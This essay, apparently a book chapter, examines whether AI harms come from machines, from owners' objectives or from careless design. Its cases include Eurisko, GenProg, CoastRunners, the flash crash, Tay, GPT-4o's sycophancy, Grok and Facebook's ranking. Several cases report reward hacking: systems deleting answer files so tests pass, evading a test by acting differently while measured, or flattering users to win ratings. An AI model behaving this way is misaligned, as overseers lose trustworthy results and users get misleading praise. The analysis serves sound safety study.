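| The company, if victims trace every break-in to it | $5 million | $2 million | Monitor |
| The company, if victims trace 30% of break-ins to it | $1.5 million | $2 million | Don't monitor |

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to add safety controls on their own. Liability would also help with this, because a careful company is at less of a disadvantage if every company has to pay for the damage it does.

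The last row of the table is a real concern. NPR reported that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn until the following week that the agent was OpenAI's. Liability therefore works much better if companies must also report such incidents. That requirement goes beyond the disclosure of training data and model designs that Gebru and colleagues asked for.

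Liability also works only up to the amount a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims would not be compensated for at least $9 trillion of it, and the company would have had no financial reason to guard against that part of the loss. Mandatory insurance could cover some of the gap. But no insurer could pay for the catastrophe that the first camp fears most, so governments would have to guard against it by setting limits in advance.

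## Do machines find methods their makers did not put into them?

Whether a company should have foreseen what its system did depends partly on how much anyone can foresee. Samuel claimed in 1960 that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Over the next six decades, researchers wrote programs that searched for their own ways of doing a task, and some found methods the researchers had never thought of. Most of these stories are funny, and nobody got hurt. They are useful for testing Samuel's claim because the researchers knew what they had written and could say what they had expected.

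### A fleet of 96 slow ships

Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko that made discoveries by modifying its own concepts and rules of thumb. In July 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships and chose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, engines and guns, so nobody could try every combination. The battles were tactically simple, so the better design usually won.

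Lenat (1983) explained in *EURISKO* how the program designed its fleet. He typed in 146 concepts from the game and a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed a feature of the fleet at random and simulated a battle between the new fleet and the old one. It then generated several rules that could explain the result, such as "more armour is better", and checked them against earlier battles. The rules that survived guided the next changes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the program ran some 10,000 battles. Lenat read the results each morning, deleted rules he thought were wrong and raised the value of those he liked.

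Most of the other players brought about 20 big ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that this was the best fleet. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five, but that left 81 ships against 15. After the second exchange it was 70 against 11, and after the fourth, 46 against one. The fifth sank the last enemy ship, though most opponents gave up early.

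The fleet also exploited details of the rules that had nothing to do with war. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Another trick turned up by accident, when a tiny lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle because no gun could hit it. A losing player could leave such a boat at the front, withdraw the other ships for repairs, and in effect start the battle again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

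The organisers banned such repairs for 1982 and changed other rules. Lenat won again, this time with a fleet mostly of fast ships with no armour. He told Johnson that the organisers then said they would end the tournament if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

It is hard to say how much of this was Eurisko's doing. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, though he said all the innovative designs came from the program. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks 40% is probably too much credit for the program, because Lenat was promoting his software. In the contributor's view, Lenat himself won the tournament and used Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) had already complained in *AM* that the techniques in Eurisko's predecessor were obscure,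 even if its performance was impressive.

For decades few outsiders could check, because Lenat kept the code to himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes finding it in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another user has since got Eurisko running with almost no changes. So the program is real, but running it doesn't show who thought of the fleet. Lenat's own paper is more telling. It reports that the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to his, though less extreme, so at least one other entrant had come close to the same idea.

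### The rule that claimed other rules' discoveries

Eurisko gave each of its rules a worth score of up to 1,000, which rose when the rule proved useful. One new rule quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In today's terms this was reward hacking, and it was hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules could modify any part of the program, including whatever safeguard Lenat might add, so he had to put a small block of code where they couldn't change it. (Another new rule held that all rules written by the machine were terrible and should go. It was one of the first rules that Eurisko deleted on its advice, which solved the problem.)

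This episode is better evidence against Samuel than the fleets are. Lenat had a motive to exaggerate how clever his program was at Traveller, but he gained nothing from a rule that did no useful work. But his own report is still the only evidence that it happened.

### Creatures that fell over for speed

Other researchers imitated natural selection through digital evolution, in which a computer generates many slightly different candidates, scores each one, and copies and alters the best to produce the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of such experiments producing unexpected results.

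In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, since a tall body moves quickly as it falls, and some somersaulted to keep going. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Another researcher, Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose above the ground, but some of the winners were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The experiment produced a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored nearly ten times as well as the creatures that actually jumped.

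A program called GenProg repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that do best on a set of tests. In one experiment, the tests compared each version's output with the right answers, which were stored in files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores, although they were obviously still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, so the tests had nothing to compare and gave every version full marks.

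Lehman and colleagues describe many more cases of this kind, including these:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored or limited | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts numbers | Whether the numbers in its output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Repairs that didn't run on forever | Use of the processor | Programs that slept forever |
| Brakes that stop a landing aircraft gently | The simulated force on the aircraft | A force so large that the computer recorded it as zero |
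| A better set of lenses | The formal optical requirements | A design with one lens more than 20 metres thick |

A researcher named Ofria wanted to keep a population of digital organisms from copying themselves any faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and deleted those that outpaced their parents. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that used their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. His original test had removed only the mutants that were fast while he was measuring, so the fast ones that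 survived were those that were slow during the test, even though they had no plan to deceive him.

Some surprises were good solutions. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two electrical signals apart. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory. The circuit performed worse when he disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to it, apparently because those parts affected it electromagnetically. An engineer would probably not have thought of using this effect.

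### The boat that never finished

The most famous case comes from reinforcement learning, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* in December 2016. Most players of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and they trained an agent to maximise the score.

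The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them again just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. To use invented numbers, suppose a racer hits 40 targets worth 100 points each and earns 4,000. In the same time, an agent that circles the lagoon 16 times and hits three targets each time earns 4,800.

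Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) attribute the fault to "reward shaping", in which a designer gives small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards are safe if going backwards loses exactly as many points as going forwards gained. If the boat gained a point for each metre towards the finish and lost one for each metre away from it, a full circle would add nothing to its score. Because the targets keep reappearing, the boat gains points on every lap. In OpenAI's account, though, the points were part of the game itself, so the researchers' error was to trust a score that someone else had designed for people who already wanted to race.

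OpenAI thought the fault might have been easy to prevent. An agent trained to imitate human players would have tried to finish the race, as nearly all players do, and a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### How the jokes became an argument

Researchers had been telling each other such stories for years, often as what Lehman and colleagues call "comic relief during talks". They rarely published the stories, because scientific papers normally describe the experiment that worked and leave out earlier attempts. Several people kept lists. On 2 April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, merged these into one public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and asked readers to send in more. She admitted that the category was somewhat vague, but restricted it to behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

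Dozens of cases from different laboratories, methods and decades suggest a common cause, whereas a single falling tower could be laughed off as one scientist's oversight. The list also made the argument easier to present, since people who worried about badly chosen objectives could now cite real cases instead of relying on fables, as Wiener had, or an imaginary paperclip factory, as Bostrom had. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used real examples in *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* to explain the problem to policymakers. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) asks students what lessons the boat holds for self-driving cars.

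Journalists mostly found these cases funny. The website Boing Boing called Krakovna's list "incredibly fun-to-read" and compared the programs to "the mischievous genies of legend". Johnson had ended his 1984 article with a joke about the rule that gained credit for other rules' discoveries, saying it had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". The press's tone is understandable, since OpenAI itself had called the boat "harmless and amusing".

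Some people erred in the other direction. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the boat as an incident and gives its timing as "post-deployment", although it was an experiment with a video game and nobody had deployed anything.

Krakovna and colleagues saw the underlying problem in such cases as a failure of abstraction rather than the bug itself. The designer works from a simplified picture of the system's surroundings, but the program operates in the actual surroundings, including any bugs. This was their reply to readers who found the cases amusing but irrelevant to the real world because real physics has no bugs. Designers outside the laboratory also have to simplify, so the same problem can arise there.

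### Nobody counted the ordinary runs

These stories can't show how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many experiments the contributors ran in total, and 90 surprises would be 9% of 1,000 experiments but 0.09% of 100,000. Researchers also tend to leave failed attempts out of papers, which hides an unknown number of cases, so the true figure could be higher than any list suggests. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers regard the phenomenon as common knowledge, and propose a survey to measure it.

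The researchers' surprise is also hard to judge from outside. Once someone has explained the falling towers, their win seems obvious, and Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this hindsight bias. But they also report that people get better at anticipating such results with practice, although even veterans are sometimes surprised. Inexperience may therefore explain part of what looks like a limit on foresight.

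All of these episodes were harmless, and most depended on conditions that made trial and error easy. Eurisko could lose thousands of simulated battles without consequence, but an aircraft braking system that had to learn on real aircraft could not try absurdly large forces. The cases therefore imply less about physical machines than about software, where a program may be able to make thousands of attempts before anyone checks.

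The stories do show that capable people can write a score themselves, have every reason to get it right, and still fail to foresee what will maximise it. Sometimes nobody else had noticed the problem either. An agent trained on the arcade game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and earned so many points that the best score by such a program rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known about the bug, even after decades of play, though they had worked on a different version.

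### How much Samuel can explain

Samuel could accept nearly all of this. Sims chose speed as the aim, and OpenAI's researchers chose the game's score. The method each program found was a "subsidiary intention", derived from its makers' aim by rules they had set up. In his comments of March 1981, four months before Eurisko's first victory, Samuel quoted Wiener's earlier view that a machine's dangers come from human shortcomings and not from a will of its own, and called it "still valid". These cases don't refute that view, and most of the faults disappeared once somebody corrected the score.

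Lenat's earlier program, AM, shows a weakness in this defence. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat later decided that it had succeeded largely because of the programming language, Lisp. Short pieces of Lisp code often happen to define useful mathematical ideas, so a program that shuffled such pieces was bound to come across some. In Samuel's sense, then, Lenat had put the mathematics into the machine by using Lisp, but he did so without realising it and took years to work this out. If people can put things into a machine without knowing it, Samuel's claim is true but does not help an owner predict what the machine will do.

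"Programmer error" also fits some cases awkwardly. Lenat wanted to win a tournament and did, so the fleets were not his mistake. The loopholes were in the game designers' rules. Thompson's circuit used physical properties of one chip, and nobody had written those properties into any program. Samuel's exception for occasional malfunctions doesn't cover this case, because the chip was working.

A mathematical result makes it harder to blame the programmer in general. Imagine a boat with three options, and compare what each is worth to the owner with what it scores:

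| What the boat does | Worth to the owner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Finishes slowly | 5 | 9 |
| Finishes fast | 10 | 10 |

The score exaggerates the value of a slow finish, but it ranks the three options in the owner's order of preference. A boat that randomly finishes fast 60% of the time and otherwise stays in the dock averages 6 for both score and value to the owner. If it switches to always finishing slowly, its score rises to 9 but its value to the owner falls to 5.

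*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) considers systems that can mix their behaviours in any proportions. It proves that for any score that distinguishes between behaviours, some change in behaviour will raise the score and lower the true value. The only exception is a score that ranks all the mixtures exactly as the owner would, so a programmer who must use an imperfect score can't avoid this flaw by being careful. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a change or that the loss will be large. The paper also proves that when a system has only a finite set of behaviours to choose from, imperfect scores without this flaw always exist.

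Shah, Varma and colleagues argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that a system can learn an unwanted goal even from a correct specification. Suppose a boat earns points only for finishing, but every training course ends at a lighthouse. On a new course with the lighthouse elsewhere, the boat might steer for the lighthouse and ignore the finish. Samuel could blame the programmer for choosing those courses, but then "error" would mean anything the programmer had failed to think of, and no example could disprove his claim.

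### How to measure foresight

In a fairer test, designers would write down every method they expect the system to find before the experiment begins. Independent judges would compare these predictions with all the runs, including the dull ones. If experienced designers predicted nearly every method, Samuel would be right in a sense that matters to owners. Wiener would have the better case if they kept missing methods even after several rounds of correction.

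In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small artificial worlds in which an agent sees one score while the testers keep a second, hidden score for the behaviour they want. By comparing the two scores on every run, testers can measure how often they diverge instead of relying on anecdotes. But the researchers designed each world around a problem they already knew about, so the tests measure how often agents run into known problems, not how often they find unknown ones.

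Recording how many corrections each task needs would also help. Sims got rid of the falling towers with one correction. Ofria's first correction only reduced the problem, and his second solved it. A group of physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the first evolved solution put all the atoms at the same point in space. They corrected their model, got another result that broke a different law of physics, and ended the collaboration.

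## Does the harm come from the machine or from the goal its owner chose?

Karl Sims had no reason to keep scoring his creatures by speed once he had watched them fall over, but the owner of a system in public use might keep an objective that harms people because it makes money. So for each case, it helps to ask whether the owner knew about the harm and kept the objective anyway. If the owner didn't know, and fixed the fault on finding out, the case supports people who see these harms as ordinary engineering problems. If the owner knew and carried on, it supports people who blame companies. The best evidence for people who fear losing control of machines would be a case where the owner tried to change the objective and couldn't.

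### A program that ignored the price

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010).

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against falling share prices. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's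 trading volume, without regard to price or time.

That rule treats volume as a proxy for demand. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a seller who takes a fixed share of it shouldn't swamp the market. But volume can also rise when nobody new wants to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts, and a few minutes later they were rapidly selling contracts back and forth to each other. Every resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster.

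To use invented numbers, suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and that fast traders resell each of the program's contracts ten times:

| Minute | Other investors' trades | Program's sales | Resales | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 19,900 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,791 | 17,910 | 29,701 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,673 | 26,730 | 39,403 |

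By the fourth minute, the program sells almost three times as much as in the second minute, although other investors want no more contracts than before. In one 14-second stretch of the real crash, fast traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which buyers came back and the price began to recover.

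By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had withdrawn, and for some shares the only bids left were placeholders as low as a penny. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 in four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

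### Who crashed the market?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, replied the day after the regulators reported. It called Waddell & Reed's orders legitimate and pointed out that they made up less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall. It also said that the program did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. CME Group had its own market to defend, but the regulators' figures support its last point, with only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts sold during the fall. The program's small share of sales means that other traders did most of the selling in the worst minutes, but the program could still have helped cause the fall, because a feedback loop can magnify the effect of a small amount of selling.

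The fast traders don't seem to have done anything unusual. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every account that traded the contract and found that these traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Together with slower firms that do similar work, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed 75,000. The regulators relied partly on an early version of this research, so it doesn't independently confirm their account. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, suggest another possible cause. Traders normally keep prices in line by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. If they stopped, Waddell & Reed would have had to rely on the buyers in a single market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

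In 2015 the US government also blamed a person. It charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with "spoofing", which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts his fake orders that day at 20% to 29% of all the orders to sell. He admitted contributing to the imbalance and had to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge later gave him a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government catch other cheats.

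If Sarao caused the crash, it was partly due to deliberate misuse. But he cancelled the main orders at about 2:40 p.m., just before the plunge, and his admission is weak evidence about causes because he made it in a settlement. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders like his, placed far from the current price, had almost no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

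Waddell & Reed knew that its program ignored the price, because the company chose the settings. In an earlier sale at least as large as the one on 6 May, it had used a more careful method, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole 6 May sale took 20 minutes. But there is no sign that the company expected a crash, and according to Nautilus, such firms may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

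The main corrections did not change the program's objective. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading of any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes (SEC, 2010). Existing rules could halt the whole market, but the fall on 6 May had not been deep enough to trigger them. City A.M.'s *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* reported that some investors welcomed the pauses as a first step and others doubted that they would work. Two years later the SEC approved limits on how far a share can move from its recent average price, set at 5% for most large companies. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, 2012) explains that the SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%.

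These are safeguards of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They haven't ended flash crashes; INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, lists others in 2013 and 2019. Still, the case mostly supports people who expect engineers and regulators to correct such faults. The crash is hard to blame on one company's goal, because it took many firms' programs, each doing roughly what its owner wanted. To measure how much Waddell & Reed's sale contributed, researchers would have to simulate the afternoon without it. They would need the code of the other trading programs, which Aldrich and colleagues say analysts can't get.

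### Tay learns from Twitter

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. It was meant to entertain people in conversation and improve with practice. Within hours, users had it praising Hitler and insulting women and Jews. Some users told it to repeat after them, and it did, but not every offensive reply was repetition. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

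Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. He said Microsoft had tested Tay for abuse but overlooked this particular attack. A similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had talked to some 40 million people in China without a comparable scandal, which may explain the company's confidence in Tay.

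Tay's racist behaviour is better described as copied from users, although press coverage treated Tay as a machine that had turned racist. The behaviour doesn't count as specification gaming, because Microsoft never described a score that Tay could raise by being offensive. Tay also passed the abuse on to people who hadn't asked for it. One of them, the game developer Zoë Quinn, replied that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

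Quinn's criticism is fair, since hardly anyone who had used Twitter in 2016 would have been surprised by what its users taught Tay. But Microsoft didn't want the abuse and dropped the system that produced it. Its next English-speaking chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. Tay therefore counts as a careless fault that its owner could correct. Microsoft has not published a log tracing each offensive post to a user's dictation, to earlier conversations or to the original training data, which would show how much of the fault lay with users.

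### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. Users soon noticed that it praised nearly everything. It applauded a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. People shared the replies mostly as jokes, though some warned that flattery could be dangerous for anyone with delusions. Altman agreed on 27 April that the model had become annoyingly sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day.

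On 2 May the company explained what it thought had happened. It trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal gives 90 points to honest criticism of a bad business plan and 50 to flattery, while users' ratings give 60 to the criticism and 85 to the flattery. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, criticism scores higher, by 84 to 57. If they count for four-fifths, flattery scores higher, by 78 to 66. OpenAI had already published rules against its models flattering users, so the flattery resembles reward hacking, although there is no evidence that the model treated it as a trick.

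Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, and the trial could hardly have caught the problem because it measured users' approval, which flattery tends to win.

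The bad update lasted only three days, which supports those who trust in correction. The objective was harder to give up. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up but still measures what users like. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with a new model, and so many people complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Those customers missed more than flattery, but their protest shows why a company may hesitate to make a popular model less agreeable. Better evidence would be figures for each update on how often the model flattered users and how much they used it. If those figures showed that OpenAI repeatedly accepted lower use in exchange for less flattery, its critics would have a weaker case.

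### Grok follows its instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X, formerly Twitter. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Four days later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts dangerous. xAI deleted many of them and apologised on 12 July.

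xAI traced the posts to a change in the written instructions that Grok receives with each request, and said the underlying model was not to blame. The change had been active for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to "tell it like it is", not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. So when a user posted something hateful, Grok replied in the same tone. Grok was partly copying its users, as Tay had, but in this case the owner had instructed the system to do so.

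Nobody at xAI is known to have wanted praise for Hitler, and the company removed the instructions once it saw the result. But it had wanted a chatbot that offended people, and a person had written the instructions. People who hold companies responsible therefore have a stronger case with Grok than with Tay. xAI had also had a warning in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. After the second scandal, the US Defense Department still announced a contract with xAI on 14 July, worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for three competitors.

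Musk gave a slightly different explanation, that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please its users. If so, the fault lay partly in how xAI had trained the model. xAI says it experimented with removing individual sentences from the instructions to find which ones caused the behavior, but it didn't publish the results. Researchers could also give the same instructions and the same hateful posts to other companies' models. If those models were blunt but didn't praise Hitler, the instructions alone would not explain what Grok did.

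### Facebook's points for arguments

Facebook had much longer to learn what effects its objective was having. In January 2018 it changed how it ranked the posts in each user's feed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to bring people closer together and improve their well-being. Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained for The Wall Street Journal show that the company was also worried because people were commenting and sharing less (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, 2021).

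The new objective was "meaningful social interactions". Staff had little more than a month to decide how to measure it, as Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and studied data on how users behaved. They settled on one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction such as a heart or an angry face, and 30 for a comment of more than a few words. An interaction between strangers earned only 0.3 times as much. Two imaginary posts show the effect:

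| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Long comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's graduation photo | 60 | 10 | 4 | 230 |
| An insult to another party's voters | 10 | 20 | 40 | 1,310 |

The insult would score 393 points even if all the people arguing under it were strangers, which is still more than the photo. The formula counts a comment the same way whether it is a congratulation or a threat.

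In November 2018, within a year of Facebook's change to its formula, one of the company's researchers found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and websites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019, other Facebook researchers reported that the new formula had led a Polish political party to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) described data showing that articles on divisive topics had done well since the change.

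Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed's chief executive had complained to Facebook about the formula, but his business depended on it. Politicians may also prefer to blame Facebook for their own insults. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said research showed that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. He was right, but the criticism was that the formula made divisions worse, not that it had started them.

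Facebook's own tests are more convincing. One part of the formula promoted posts that long chains of people were likely to share or comment on. Data scientists found that reducing its influence on political and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The team then proposed extending the change to other posts. According to a colleague's memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but said "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the number of interactions. In September 2020 Facebook told employees that the formula would soon give angry reactions no weight.

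Facebook knew about the harm by late 2018, had a partial remedy that worked by 2020, and limited the remedy to protect the objective. Of the five cases, this one best supports people who blame companies. It also shows that finding a fix, which the engineering view emphasises, may not be enough if the owner doesn't want to accept its effect on the objective. Facebook still controlled the system, because its staff could change the points whenever executives agreed. The full test results would show how much harm each rejected change would have prevented and how much it would have reduced interactions.

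### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook's ranking concerns events before the 2018 formula, so the formula can't have caused them. In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. At the time, Facebook already ranked posts partly by likes, comments and shares.

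A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Myanmar's military was the main perpetrator of the violence. It called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. But it did not determine how far posts had led to violence, and called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, telling journalists that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018)).

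Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further and concluded that the company, by then called Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Amnesty International argued that Facebook's ranking and recommendation systems had actively promoted hatred because hatred kept people on the platform. This disputed Facebook's long-standing claim to be a neutral platform that malicious people had misused (Fortune, 2022).

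The evidence is much better for some of the claims in Amnesty International's conclusion than for others. There is little doubt that Buddhist nationalist groups and people linked to the military posted large amounts of hatred against the Rohingya on Facebook. One widely shared post called a human rights defender a traitor, and commenters demanded his death. The mission repeatedly reported the post to Facebook and called the company's response slow and ineffective.

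The evidence that ranking spread such posts further is reasonable but indirect. In 2014 Facebook supported a local peace campaign by releasing stickers that users could put on hateful posts. An activist who promoted the stickers told Amnesty International that the ranking system counted each one as a sign of enjoyment and showed the post to more people. If so, the system relied on a bad proxy, since it counted objections as approval. Facebook's researchers also wrote in 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, but that finding wasn't about Myanmar. No published figures show how many people there saw hateful posts only because of the ranking.

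The hardest claim to establish is that this extra exposure led to killing. The army organised the campaign, and the state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades, so the army might have attacked them even if Facebook had never come to Myanmar. Facebook could still have made the campaign easier by leading civilians to join in or accept it. The link between a post and violence is better documented in Mandalay, where in July 2014 a false accusation that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman went viral and deadly riots followed. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. Even there, it is unclear how much the post spread because of the ranking and how much because people passed it on.

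The evidence that Facebook neglected clear warnings is stronger. Local activists warned the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, some of them in person at its California headquarters. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar. It admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and later said it had hired dozens more moderators. Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022) reports that when refugees asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, to fund a $1 million education project, Meta refused, saying that Facebook "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities". Meta told Amnesty that lawsuits prevented it from discussing the years before 2017.

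Myanmar therefore supports the case against Facebook more firmly on neglect than on ranking. The military also deliberately misused the platform, which would have been dangerous even without ranking. Facebook's records, if they survive, could settle part of the question by showing how many views of anti-Rohingya posts came from its recommendations and how many from accounts that people already followed. Investigators could then check whether civilians joined in the violence more often in places where recommendations spread the most hatred. The UN mission regretted in 2018 that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech even for the country as a whole.

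## How much do false reports and staged tests show?

People still argue about how much harm Facebook's ranking did in Myanmar, but the ranking and the killings were both real. Some of the best-known stories about machines escaping control have much less basis in fact. In 2017 newspapers reported a routine change to a Facebook experiment as a panicked shutdown, and in 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation that nobody had run. The blackmail stories of 2025 are harder to classify, because real AI models wrote the threats but researchers had invented the company, the engineer and the affair.

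### The bots that stopped using English

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes programs that Facebook's AI researchers built to haggle over books, hats and balls by typing messages. Each program had its own secret values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both sides got nothing if they couldn't agree. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward them for the deals they got.

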